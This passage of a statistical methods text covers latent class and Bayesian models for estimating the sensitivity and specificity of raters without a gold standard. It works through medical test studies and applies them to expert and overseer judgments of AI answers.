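In a second case, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. University records supplied the truth. The model estimated that the first question missed 2% of those with a poor grade, but it missed 26%. For the third question, the figures were 1% and 25%. Graduates who forgot or hid a poor grade probably did so however the question was worded, and the model treated their consistent answers as correct.

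False positives in that survey were rare, and the model estimated their rate fairly well, though for one question its estimate was slightly too high (3.2% instead of 2.9%). Spencer also constructs a case in which the model greatly overstates one kind of error, because a recorded feature of the items determines the raters' verdicts and is linked to the truth within the model's classes. So the estimates are often optimistic, but researchers can't treat them as a guaranteed upper limit on accuracy.

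The truth may also have more than two states. An AI answer can be right for the wrong reasons, or correct except for one detail, and an expert and an overseer may judge such cases the same way. Schofield (2021) examined two-class models fitted to data with extra hidden classes. Routine checks of fit cannot reliably detect this violation, but it is "major with regard to the resulting bias".

### What a check of fit can catch

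Extra strata supply spare counts for a check, but these can't reveal shared errors that stay constant from stratum to stratum.

Each stratum is a mixture of correct and wrong answers. As the prevalence of correct answers changes, the proportions of the four possible pairs of verdicts move along a straight line, from their values among wrong answers to their values among correct ones. Adding strata gives more points on this line but doesn't show where it ends. The Hui–Walter model places the ends at the two points where the verdicts are independent. When errors are shared, the true ends are elsewhere on the line, but the model fits just as well because the proportions still lie on a straight line.

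*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* concludes that researchers cannot in general drop the assumption of conditional independence. Without it, the model is not identified, and adding raters alone doesn't fix this, because each extra rater adds new counts but also new ways for errors to coincide. Four or more raters can be enough if researchers restrict which errors may be linked, but they then have to justify the restriction.

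Differences in accuracy between strata can bend the line, so a third stratum might reveal them, but the bend may be slight. For example, the first failure could include a middle stratum of 400 items, with 60% of the answers correct and both raters five percentage points less accurate than in the easier stratum. The expert then accepts 236 answers, the overseer accepts 256 and both accept 176. Given the expert's 236, the faulty estimates from the other two strata predict that the overseer accepts 259 and both accept 177. Sampling error is around 11 items, so detecting the discrepancy of three would take more than 50 times as many items.

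Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) tested such checks in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, using simulations modeled on three real medical studies. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, the checks lacked the power to detect violations of independence large enough to matter. The standard versions were also unreliable when some combinations of results were rare. A parametric bootstrap helped with that problem. It generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model and counts how often the model fits them as badly as it fits the real data.

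When a model fails a fit check, several changes may fix it. A cervical screening study, *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test*, used four tests, and the two-class model clearly failed to fit. Linking errors within two pairs of tests gave an acceptable fit (p = 0.12), and so did a model with three hidden classes and one link (p = 0.30). Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show more generally that with few tests, the data may not distinguish between models of how errors are linked. Choosing the wrong model biases estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

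### Remedies and their price

If researchers knew the size of the shared errors, they could correct for them. In the second failure, subtracting 0.03 from both covariances before applying the formulas recovers every true value. Researchers will rarely know the size, but they can try several values and see how much the answer changes. The table shows the results for the counts in the second failure, assuming that the covariance is the same for correct and wrong answers.

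| Assumed covariance | Overseer Se | Overseer Sp | Expert Se | Expert Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 0.015 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.03 (true) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.045 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Every row fits the counts perfectly. The overseer's specificity is below the expert's in every row, and it ranges from 0.61 to 0.69, which may be precise enough for some purposes.

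The covariance has an upper limit because, among correct answers, the share that both raters accept can't exceed the share that the less sensitive rater accepts. With sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the covariance is therefore at most 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.085. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.10 for wrong answers.

Dendukuri and Joseph use this range in a Bayesian model. They give the two covariances prior distributions between zero and their maximum values, alongside priors for the tests' accuracy. They apply the model to 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who took two tests for the parasite *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 25% and a blood test for 77%. The estimated share infected was 76% (95% interval 52% to 91%) under conditional independence and 85% (54% to 99%) with the covariances included. Fixing the covariances at their highest possible values raised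 the estimate to 91%.

This approach widens the interval. It also makes the result depend on the prior, however large the sample is, because two tests on one population can't identify the covariances. Dendukuri and Joseph suggest that the model can serve as a sensitivity analysis when nothing is known about the dependence. However, in its simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that allowing for linked errors among infected people reduced precision very little, and it recommends doing so even when researchers are unsure whether the errors are linked.

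Assuming independence is especially hard to defend when the judges are AI models. The AgentRewardBench analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite found substantial dependence between judges, even among attempts of the same length and true status. In their own simulation, three judges shared a source of error and the true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. They stress that the verdicts can't be used to determine how much dependence to allow for. That limit has to come from other evidence, such as human labels.

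Letting accuracy differ between strata makes the accuracies even harder to estimate, because every stratum then has more unknowns than counts. The model needs a prior that keeps each rater's accuracies similar across strata, and the estimates depend on how similar the prior makes them. In the first failure, assuming no loss of accuracy in the harder stratum gives an estimate of 0.51 for the overseer's specificity in the easier one. Assuming a ten-point loss allows the true value of 0.65, and both versions fit every count.

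Researchers can avoid that prior by fitting a separate model to each group when they suspect that accuracy differs. Bodenham, Mazeri and colleagues (2021), in *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, evaluated two blood tests for exposure to *Brucella* bacteria in Tanzanian livestock. They fitted separate Hui–Walter models for cattle, sheep and goats, each with pastoralist and other herds as its two strata. One test's estimated sensitivity was 0.62 in cattle, 0.56 in goats and 0.41 in sheep. But each model was fitted to only one species' data, and exposure was rare, at 3% to 6% in pastoralist herds and below 1% in the others. The 95% interval for sheep ran from 0.24 to 0.64, which is too wide to tell with much confidence whether the test is less sensitive in sheep than in cattle.

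For an oversight experiment, this would mean finding two groups with different prevalences within each level of difficulty. Dividing the items by several features at once soon leaves too little data in each group. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. With 600 expert labels for measuring a judge's accuracy, the combinations with at least five correct and five wrong labelled attempts covered 21% of the attempts they wanted to score. With 4,800 labels, the combinations that met this threshold covered 81%.

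## Fitting a Bayesian model with a prior on expert accuracy

A researcher who can't find two suitable strata has only one table of verdicts, with three independent counts for five unknowns. Knowing the expert's sensitivity and specificity exactly would reduce the unknowns to three, but researchers usually know only roughly how good an expert is. A Bayesian model can use this rough knowledge. The researcher expresses it as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values an unknown might have. The model then combines the prior with the counts to produce a *posterior*, an updated distribution over the same values.

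### The model for one stratum

The model starts from the same four probabilities as before, one for each combination of the raters' verdicts. Given those probabilities, a multinomial distribution describes how likely any set of four counts is.

Each of the five unknowns also needs a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and whose mean is a / (a + b). Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, explain that these numbers work like the results of an earlier sample. A Beta(54, 6) prior on the expert's sensitivity carries about as much information as watching the expert judge 60 correct answers and accept 54. Its mean is 0.90, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.81 and 0.96. A Beta(9, 1) prior, which Lewis and Torgerson use for two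 tests that they expect to be reasonably good, also has a mean of 0.90, but it is equivalent to only ten items, so its 95% range is wider, from 0.66 to nearly 1. A Beta(1, 1) prior is flat, which means it treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

In the worked example, the researcher might choose Beta(54, 6) for the expert's sensitivity and Beta(51, 9) for the expert's specificity, as if the expert had rejected 51 of 60 wrong answers. The overseer's accuracy and the prevalence get flat priors.

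There is no simple formula for the posterior, so a computer explores it by random sampling. Joseph and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between guessing the true status of the items and updating the error rates. Suppose that the sampler's current values happen to be the true ones. By Bayes' rule, it calculates each answer's chance of being correct from the two verdicts, and then draws the number of correct answers at random. One draw for the easier stratum might look like this:

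| Verdicts | Answers | Chance of being correct | Drawn as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 249 | 98% | 245 |
| Only overseer accepts | 51 | 53% | 29 |
| Only expert accepts | 51 | 85% | 42 |
| Both reject | 49 | 10% | 6 |

In this draw, 322 answers are correct, of which the expert accepted 287 and rejected 35. The sampler adds the imagined 54 and 6 to these counts and draws a new value for the expert's sensitivity from Beta(341, 41). The expert rejected 65 of the 78 wrong answers, so the new specificity comes from Beta(116, 22). The overseer's flat priors add one item to each count, which gives Beta(275, 49) for sensitivity and Beta(53, 27) for specificity. The new prevalence comes from Beta(323, 79). The sampler then uses the new values to redraw the true statuses.

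The expectation–maximisation algorithm alternates in a similar way but converges on a single best estimate, whereas the Gibbs sampler draws new values in each cycle, and these draws together approximate the posterior. Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles, discarded the first 500, and repeated each analysis from several starting points to check that the results agreed.

### Two tests for a parasite

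Joseph and colleagues first used this method on a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees who had arrived in Montreal between July 1982 and February 1983. Dendukuri and Joseph later used the same survey to study shared errors. The stool examination for *Strongyloides* was positive for 40 people (24.7%), the blood test was positive for 125 (77.2%), and both were positive for 38.

Parasitologists expected both raw figures to be wrong because a stool examination misses many infections, and a blood test can react to other parasites or stay positive after a cure. The researchers reviewed the literature and consulted a panel from the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases to agree on a 95% range for each test's sensitivity and specificity. They converted each range to a beta distribution and used a flat prior for the prevalence.

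| Quantity | Panel's range | Beta prior | Prior median (95% interval) | Posterior median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool Se | 5–45% | 4.44, 13.31 | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool Sp | 90–100% | 71.25, 3.75 | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Blood Se | 65–95% | 21.96, 5.49 | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Blood Sp | 35–100% | 4.10, 1.76 | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |
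| Prevalence | None | 1, 1 | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |

These estimates depend heavily on the stool examination's specificity. A technician has to see the parasite under a microscope, so false positives are rare and nearly all of the 40 people with a positive stool result must have been infected. The blood test was positive for 38 of those 40, which is why its estimated sensitivity rose from 0.81 to 0.89. At least 50 of the 87 people who tested positive only on the blood test were probably infected, as were about ten of the 35 who tested negative on both.

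The posterior for the blood test's specificity barely differed from its prior. With a prevalence of 76%, only about 39 of the 162 people were uninfected, and the data don't show which ones. The posterior interval of 0.36 to 0.95 therefore mostly reflects the panel's opinion. The same can easily happen with an expert's specificity in an oversight experiment where the AI is usually right, and someone who sees only the posterior might think it was estimated mainly from the data.

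Joseph and colleagues also show that treating a test's uncertain accuracy as exactly known can make the interval for the prevalence much narrower. Using the blood test alone, with its sensitivity fixed at 80% and its specificity at 70%, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 99%. With the panel's priors instead, it runs from 23% to 99%. Combining both tests gives a narrower interval than either test alone, though its lower end drops from 52% to 41% if all the prior ranges are ten points wider.

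### Which figures need a prior

The model needs outside information about at least two of its five unknowns. If the goal is to estimate the overseer's accuracy, those should be the expert's sensitivity and specificity. The estimate of the overseer's sensitivity depends on one of these and the estimate of the overseer's specificity depends on the other, so a prior on only one can leave an error that more data won't remove.

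Call the raters' acceptance rates m(overseer) and m(expert), and let p be the share of items that both accept. Under conditional independence,

Se(overseer) = [p − m(overseer) × (1 − Sp(expert))] / [m(expert) − (1 − Sp(expert))].

The expert's sensitivity does not appear in this formula. In the easier stratum, it gives (0.6225 − 0.75 × 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.85. The matching formula for the overseer's specificity contains the expert's sensitivity but not the expert's specificity:

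1 − Sp(overseer) = [m(overseer) × Se(expert) − p] / [Se(expert) − m(expert)].

Suppose the researcher knows that the expert's sensitivity is exactly 0.90 but uses flat priors for everything else. With unlimited items like those in the easier stratum, the model correctly estimates the overseer's specificity as 0.65. But the expert's specificity could still be anything from 0.49 to 1, so the overseer's sensitivity could be anything from 0.83 to 1. The posterior mean for the overseer's sensitivity is 0.90, while the true value is 0.85. Better information about the expert's sensitivity can't reduce this error, because the researcher already knows it exactly.

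*Simulation studies on the estimation of sensitivity and specificity* (Inao, Okada and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern. The simulations had 2,000 people each take two independent tests, both with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, at prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. The informative priors were centred on the true values and carried the weight of between five and 500 imagined people. When only one test's sensitivity had an informative prior, the estimate of the other test's sensitivity had a constant bias, however strong the prior was. An informative prior on only one test's specificity biased the estimate of the other test's specificity in the same way.

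Putting priors on both the sensitivity and the specificity of one test worked better. The bias in the estimate of the other test's sensitivity generally shrank as the priors became stronger, at least at the higher prevalences. Some bias remained when infections were very rare, even with the first test's accuracy fixed at its true values. At a prevalence of 0.5%, only about ten of the 2,000 people were infected, which is too few to measure sensitivity well under any prior.

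Inao and colleagues recommend an informative prior on either the sensitivity or the specificity of both tests. This is poor advice for an oversight experiment, because a prior on the overseer's accuracy would partly assume what the experiment is meant to measure. It is better to find evidence for both the expert's sensitivity and the expert's specificity. The expert's sensitivity needs particular care when most answers are correct, because in the easier stratum a one-point error in it shifts the estimate of the overseer's specificity by about 2.7 points.

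### Flat priors are not neutral

Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, strongly advise against flat priors on error rates that the data can't identify, though a flat prior on the expert may look cautious. If many combinations of values fit the counts equally well and the prior doesn't favour any of them, very different error rates remain equally plausible after the analysis. The estimate is then an average over values that nobody had a reason to consider. They recommend using informative priors and comparing the results from several of them.

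Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, treat the mirror solution as a separate problem and recommend solving it by requiring a positive Youden index for every test. This constraint also changes the priors. If a rater's sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity can be anything above 0.1, but if the sensitivity is 0.2, the specificity must be above 0.8. High values become more probable, so a flat prior turns into something like Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 instead of 0.50.

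Applying the constraint to an overseer sets the prior mean of the overseer's Youden index to one third and rules out the possibility that the AI systematically misleads the overseer. Constraining only the expert is enough, as with the Hui–Walter formulas.

The constraint should apply to the sum of sensitivity and specificity, not to each separately. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small AI model that wrongly accepted 78.6% of bad answers but wrongly rejected only 12.2% of good ones. Its Youden index was positive, at 0.09, but requiring both sensitivity and specificity to exceed one half would have excluded its true error rates.

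Some priors in current use are only slightly more informative than flat ones. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses flat priors for AI judges and Beta(1, 0.5) for human annotators, to express trust in the humans. That prior still gives a 29% chance that an annotator's sensitivity is below one half. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) presents the R package *rater*, whose default prior carries as much weight as eight imagined items labelled with 60% accuracy. Such weak priors may be harmless when every item has several labels, but they cannot supply the missing information when there is only one expert and one overseer.

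### Where the prior can come from

The most direct evidence for the prior comes from testing the experts on items with known answers. If an expert accepts 54 of 60 correct answers, the prior on their sensitivity can be Beta(54, 6). But questions with known answers are often easier than those in the experiment, because somebody was able to settle them. If the expert's true sensitivity is 0.90 on the test questions but 0.80 on the experiment's, this prior gives only a 1.4% probability to values of 0.80 or below, and a single stratum doesn't contain the information needed to correct it.

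Researchers can give less weight to results from test items, for example by counting four test items as one. This turns Beta(54, 6) into Beta(13.5, 1.5) and roughly doubles the standard deviation, from 0.04 to 0.075. The mean is still 0.90, so researchers who expect the real items to be harder should lower it too. Experts should not know which items are tests, because they may take more care with those items.

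Measuring expert accuracy for the prior also requires questions with known answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set and treats the human labels as true. If researchers measured experts against an answer key written by similar experts, the key's errors would end up in the prior. Program tests and formal proofs avoid this problem where available.

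**Adjudicated disagreements.** Many projects have two experts label an item and a third person settle disputes, and researchers can count how often each expert lost. This count misses every item on which both experts made the same mistake, because nobody reviews those items. Suppose two experts like the one in the worked example label the easier stratum, and the adjudicator is always right. If their errors are independent, each expert appears to have a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.87, close to the true 0.90 and 0.85. If their errors have a covariance of 0.03 among both correct and wrong answers, the apparent figures rise to 0.94 and 0.91. A real adjudicator who has seen both experts' arguments can also side with the wrong expert.

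The experts' agreement rate can't replace adjudication as a measure of their accuracy, because it can be lower or higher than their accuracy. In the easier stratum, where each expert judges 89% of the answers correctly, the two experts with independent errors would agree on 80.5% of the answers. With the shared errors, they would agree on 86.5% while being no more accurate. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every answer.

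The formula that Dekoninck and colleagues used for proof judges converts agreement into accuracy, but only if errors are independent. It gives the correct 89% in the first case and 93% in the second. Researchers who base a prior on double-labelled items shouldn't also enter those labels as data in the main model, since this would count them twice.

**Published rates.** Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. They advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures, because a test that performs well on laboratory samples may do worse in the field. The same caution applies to experts' published scores. GPQA's match rate of 65%, for instance, comes from experts who answered hard multiple-choice questions themselves. Judging an answer written by an AI is a different task, and a single match rate doesn't give sensitivity and specificity separately.

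**Elicitation.** Researchers can also ask people who know the experts' work, as Joseph and colleagues did with their panel. Questions about counts, such as "Out of 100 wrong answers like these, how many would a typical expert catch?", are probably easier to answer than questions about probabilities. People should give their ranges separately before discussing them, so that one confident person doesn't determine the result.

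The weakness of elicitation is that experts may overrate themselves or their colleagues. In the *Strongyloides* study, some people thought even the 90% lower limit for the stool examination's specificity was too cautious, and the data gave little evidence of whether they were right. Lewis and Torgerson consider it essential that researchers can justify such a prior. For experts who label AI answers, elicitation is probably best used to adjust the results of a test on items with known answers, for example by asking how much harder the new items are.

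### From a range to a beta distribution

Joseph and colleagues convert a range with two conditions. The mean of the beta distribution equals the centre of the range, and its standard deviation equals a quarter of the range's width. These determine the number of imagined items:

a + b = mean × (1 − mean) / (standard deviation)² − 1.

Suppose a panel puts the expert's sensitivity between 82% and 98%. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so a + b = 0.09 / 0.0016 − 1 = 55.25. Multiplying by 0.90 and 0.10 gives Beta(49.7, 5.5), which is close to the 54 out of 60 used above.

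The rule reproduces three of the four priors in the *Strongyloides* study. For the fourth, the blood test's specificity, it gives about Beta(4.9, 2.4) instead of the published Beta(4.1, 1.76), which lowers the mean slightly, from 0.70 to 0.675.

Another method builds the prior from the most likely value and one limit. *Chapter 2 Distributions*, part of an online course book on latent class models, uses the function *epi.betabuster* in the epiR package. If the most likely sensitivity is 0.85 and the researcher is 97.5% sure that it exceeds 0.75, the function returns Beta(62.7, 11.9). This prior carries as much weight as test results on about 75 items, so researchers should consider whether they really know that much.

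The researcher can check the prior by simulating from it. When many values are drawn from Beta(49.7, 5.5), 95% of them lie between 0.81 and 0.96. The panel had allowed for values up to 0.98, so the conversion has cut off some of the top of the panel's range. This happens because the conversion rule ignores the fact that beta distributions with a mean near 1 are lopsided. If the difference matters, the researcher can search for the beta distribution whose 2.5% and 97.5% points are closest to the panel's limits.

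Experts can discuss simulated verdicts more easily than probabilities. For each draw from Beta(54, 6), the researcher can simulate an expert who judges 50 correct answers. In about 95% of these batches, the expert accepts between 39 and 49 answers. If the panel wouldn't be surprised if an expert accepted only 35, the prior is too narrow. The researcher can check the prior on specificity in the same way, using simulated verdicts on wrong answers.

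It also helps to simulate whole tables of verdicts from known error rates and fit the model to them, to check whether it recovers those rates. A good fit to the real data doesn't show this, because many wrong priors will fit the real table almost perfectly.

### More strata and missing labels

The same model works for several strata if the raters' accuracy is the same in all of them. In each cycle, the sampler draws the true statuses in every stratum, then updates each prevalence from its own stratum and the error rates from all strata together. In the worked example, using both strata adds about 480 real correct answers to the 60 imagined ones in the expert's prior. The difference in prevalence between the strata also provides information about the expert's accuracy that a single stratum couldn't.

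According to *Chapter 7 Multiple populations*, from the same course book, the model needs no informative priors if there are two or more strata and the raters' errors are independent. Inao and colleagues state that the accuracy of two tests can't be identified even with several populations, which contradicts Hui and Walter's solution. The Hui–Walter formulas usually failed in Inao and colleagues' comparison of methods, but the two populations seem to have had the same prevalence, which would explain the failures.

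The chapter's advice on shared errors is less reliable, because extra strata can't reveal shared errors that stay constant across strata. The chapter adds one covariance for correct answers and one for wrong answers, and concludes that no informative priors are necessary because three strata give nine independent counts for nine unknowns. Two pieces of outside information are still missing. Denwood and colleagues go further and advise never including such covariances with only two tests.

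With many strata, such as 18 subjects, the researcher can also assume that the prevalences come from a common distribution and estimate its mean and spread. The prevalence estimate for a small stratum then also uses data from the others. *Chapter 7 Multiple populations* applies this to pregnancy tests on cows in 18 dairy herds, where it reduces the unknowns from 22 to six, not counting the individual herds' prevalences.

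A similar assumption can help with a pool of experts. Pullin and colleagues describe a version in which each rater's accuracy comes from a common distribution, so an expert who labelled only a few items gets an estimate closer to the pool's average. Researchers who have test results for a particular expert can also give that expert a separate prior.

The model can keep items with only one label by leaving out the probability of the missing verdict. In the easier stratum, an answer that no expert judged has a 91% chance of being correct if the overseer accepted it and a 48% chance if the overseer rejected it. These items make the estimate of the overseer's acceptance rate more precise, but on their own they give no information about the expert. *BayesJudge* (2026), a model for comparing pairs of AI answers, also allows a different set of human raters for every item.

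The model remains valid with missing labels if researchers choose items for expert review at random or based on variables in the model, such as the stratum or the overseer's verdict. If they send experts the items that look most doubtful and don't record how doubtful each one looked, the reviewed items will be harder than the rest, and the model will apply the raters' accuracy on hard items to every item.

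### Software

Most of these models run in JAGS, a free program for Bayesian sampling that researchers usually control from R. *Chapter 1 About this document*, the course book's introduction, uses JAGS 4.3.1 with the R packages R2jags and rjags, and epiR to construct priors. The researcher specifies the four probabilities and the priors in about a dozen lines of code.

The *runjags* package can write that code automatically. Its function *template_huiwalter* takes a table of verdicts and produces a model for any number of raters and strata (Denwood, 2025). It accepts missing verdicts and can compare the observed counts with the model's predictions. Its priors are flat by default, so for an oversight experiment with one stratum, the user has to enter the priors on the expert's accuracy by hand.

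Pullin and colleagues' *rater* package uses Stan, another sampling program, and is convenient when many experts have each labelled different items. It takes one row per verdict, so missing labels need no special treatment. But it fits a single prevalence, so it can't replace a model with several strata. Pullin and colleagues recommend full sampling over a faster search for the single best estimate, because the search tends to produce error rates too close to 0 or 1.

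People who don't want to write code can also use ready-made tools. Gómez-Buendia and Firestone's *Results of the combined diagnostic tests* offers a web page where users enter the counts and R and JAGS run in the background. An older program from McGill University handles one to three tests in one group and lets users enter the beta parameters directly, but it requires WinBUGS, a predecessor of JAGS. UC Davis' *Diagnostic Test Se and Sp Estimation* provides WinBUGS code for two tests in two populations.

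With any program, researchers should run several chains of samples from different starting points and check that the chains agree. R-hat, a standard measure of agreement, compares variation between chains with variation within them. Pullin and colleagues cite an upper limit of 1.01. Unidentified models often need long runs because the sampler moves slowly between combinations of values that fit equally well. Agreement between chains shows only that the sampler has found the posterior, so Denwood and colleagues advise checking whether the model is identified before fitting it, rather than relying on reasonable-looking results.

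## Measuring how far the result depends on the prior

When one expert and one overseer judge a single stratum, the prior on the expert's accuracy supplies information that the verdicts don't, so the estimate of the overseer's accuracy can depend more on the prior than on the data. Researchers can measure this dependence by replacing the prior with a series of fixed values for the expert's sensitivity and specificity and calculating what each pair implies about the overseer's accuracy.

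### Every expert accuracy implies one overseer accuracy

In the pooled counts of the worked example, both raters accept 384 of the 800 answers, only the overseer accepts 136, only the expert accepts 96 and both reject 184. If their errors are conditionally independent, the formulas for correcting the overseer's score with a known expert give these results:

| Assumed expert Se | Assumed expert Sp | Implied prevalence | Overseer Se | Overseer Sp | Overseer accuracy | Expert accuracy |
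|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 61% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 60% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 62% | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 64% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Every row reproduces the four counts exactly. The top row is the overseer's score if we assume the expert is perfect, and the third row has the true values. In the last row, the overseer is more accurate than the expert. More items would not narrow the range, because these counts already contain no sampling noise.

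The overseer's implied accuracy rises as the expert's accuracy falls, because more of the disagreements between the two then count as the expert's mistakes. Near the true values, lowering the expert's sensitivity by one point raises the overseer's implied accuracy by about 0.56 points, compared with only 0.16 points for specificity. With counts like these, a researcher who can check only one of the two figures should check the sensitivity.

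### What the verdicts determine and what they leave to the prior

Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, explains how a Bayesian model behaves in this situation by rewriting the unknowns in two parts. The first part contains everything that affects the data, and the second has no effect on the data once the first is fixed.

In the pooled table, the part that the data determine consists of three proportions: the share of items that both raters accept, the share that only the overseer accepts and the share that only the expert accepts. The model has five unknowns, so two more quantities are needed to complete the description, and the expert's sensitivity and specificity will do. As the number of items grows, the posterior for the three proportions narrows to a point. But for any given values of the three proportions, the posterior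 for the expert's sensitivity and specificity is the same as the prior for them given those proportions. In Gustafson's notation, with φ_I for the identified part and φ_N for the rest,

f(φ_N | φ_I, data) = f(φ_N | φ_I).

The posterior for the expert's accuracy can still differ from the researcher's original prior. That prior usually links the expert's accuracy to the proportions, so learning about the proportions changes which accuracies are plausible. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*.

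In the worked example, the expert accepted 384 of the 520 answers that the overseer accepted, or 74%. Those 520 answers include both correct and wrong ones, and an expert who is better than chance accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The expert's sensitivity must therefore be at least 0.74. The expert also rejected 184 of the 280 answers that the overseer rejected, so by the same reasoning the expert's specificity must be at least 0.66.

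Within these limits, the data have only a mild influence. If the overseer's accuracy and the prevalence have flat priors, a change of variables shows that, with unlimited data, the posterior density of the expert's sensitivity (Se) is zero below 0.74 and elsewhere proportional to the prior density divided by (Se − 0.60), where 0.60 is the expert's acceptance rate. With the Beta(54, 6) prior from the previous section, the central 95% interval for Se is 0.81 to 0.96 before any data and 0.80 to 0.96 after infinitely many items.

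With a flat prior, indirect learning is much stronger. The mean of the expert's sensitivity rises from 0.50 to 0.85. Most of this rise comes from the cut-off at 0.74, and the prior still determines the value within the remaining range, so the data have not measured the sensitivity. The resulting estimate of the overseer's specificity is 0.75, although the true value is 0.65.

Gustafson divides the error of such an estimate into a bias that depends on the prior and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of items grows. Once the sampling error is small compared with the bias, more items help little. With the priors Beta(54, 6) and Beta(51, 9) on the expert, the 95% interval for the overseer's accuracy is about 0.13 wide with 800 items and just over 0.10 wide with 8,000, and it never gets narrower than 0.10 however many items are added.

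### One stratum with a prior against two strata without one

A second stratum identifies the model. Gustafson tested whether finding one is always better than relying on a prior by simulating two imperfect tests of whether people had been exposed to some risk. Each data set had 2,000 people in two groups whose prevalences differed by seven percentage points. The aim was to estimate the overall prevalence, which in an oversight experiment would be the share of correct answers.

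The simulations covered two situations, with 200 data sets each. In one, 30% of people were exposed, both tests had a sensitivity of 0.80, and their specificities were 0.75 and 0.90. In the other, 15% were exposed, the sensitivities were 0.95 and 0.90, and the specificities were 0.65 and 0.85.

Gustafson used two rough priors, Beta(18, 4) with a mean of 0.82 and Beta(10, 1) with a mean of 0.91, to express the opinion that both tests are good but imperfect. Each prior applied to all four sensitivities and specificities, so neither prior favored one test over the other. Prevalences always had flat priors. The table gives errors in percentage points of prevalence, and "typical error" means the root-mean-square error.

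| True prevalence | Strata in the model | Prior on accuracies | Bias | Typical error | 80% intervals containing the truth | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | One | Beta(18, 4) | −1.2 | 1.9 | 100% | 13 |
| 30% | One | Beta(10, 1) | −3.2 | 3.7 | 100% | 19 |
| 30% | Two | Flat | +4.7 | 6.4 | 93% | 22 |
| 30% | Two | Beta(18, 4) | −0.5 | 2.1 | 98% | 12 |
| 15% | One | Beta(18, 4) | +7.4 | 7.6 | 4% | 11 |
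| 15% | One | Beta(10, 1) | +5.0 | 5.4 | 91% | 15 |
| 15% | Two | Flat | +12.2 | 13.3 | 23% | 22 |
| 15% | Two | Beta(18, 4) | +6.9 | 7.2 | 6% | 11 |

In both situations, one stratum with either rough prior gave smaller errors than two strata with flat priors. Adding the second stratum while keeping the Beta(18, 4) prior made almost no difference. With a gap of only seven points, data from 2,000 people provided little information, so it hardly mattered whether the model was formally identified.

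In the second situation, only 4% of the 80% intervals contained the true prevalence with one stratum and the Beta(18, 4) prior. The likely cause is the test with a specificity of 0.65, since this prior gives only a 3% chance to a value that low. Most people were unexposed, so the test produced many false positives, and a model with a prior favoring higher specificity would count some of them as real exposures. On average, the model estimated a prevalence of about 22%, when the true value was 15%.

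With a second stratum, the intervals from the wrong prior still contained the truth only 6% of the time. Flat priors made the intervals twice as long, but coverage was only 23%. The Beta(10, 1) prior achieved 91% coverage, although it gives a specificity of 0.65 or less an even smaller probability, about 1%. It is hard to predict how well a prior's intervals will perform by looking at the prior.

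In the first situation, when the model had one stratum, the 80% intervals contained the truth in every simulated data set, although they should have missed it in a fifth of them. These intervals include uncertainty about the tests' accuracy, but that accuracy was the same in every data set. An 80% Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have 80% coverage only on average over truths drawn from the prior.

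Gustafson also checked this kind of average by drawing new accuracies from one of the two priors and new prevalences from a flat distribution for each data set. When the one-stratum model used the prior that generated the accuracies, its 80% intervals contained the truth in 77% of data sets for one prior and 82% for the other. The gap between the groups was often large in these data sets, so the two-stratum model did much better than before. With accuracies drawn from Beta(10, 1), the two-stratum model with flat priors had a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 4.7 points for the one-stratum model with the correct prior. With accuracies drawn from Beta(18, 4), the typical errors were 6.5 points for two strata and 5.7 points for one.

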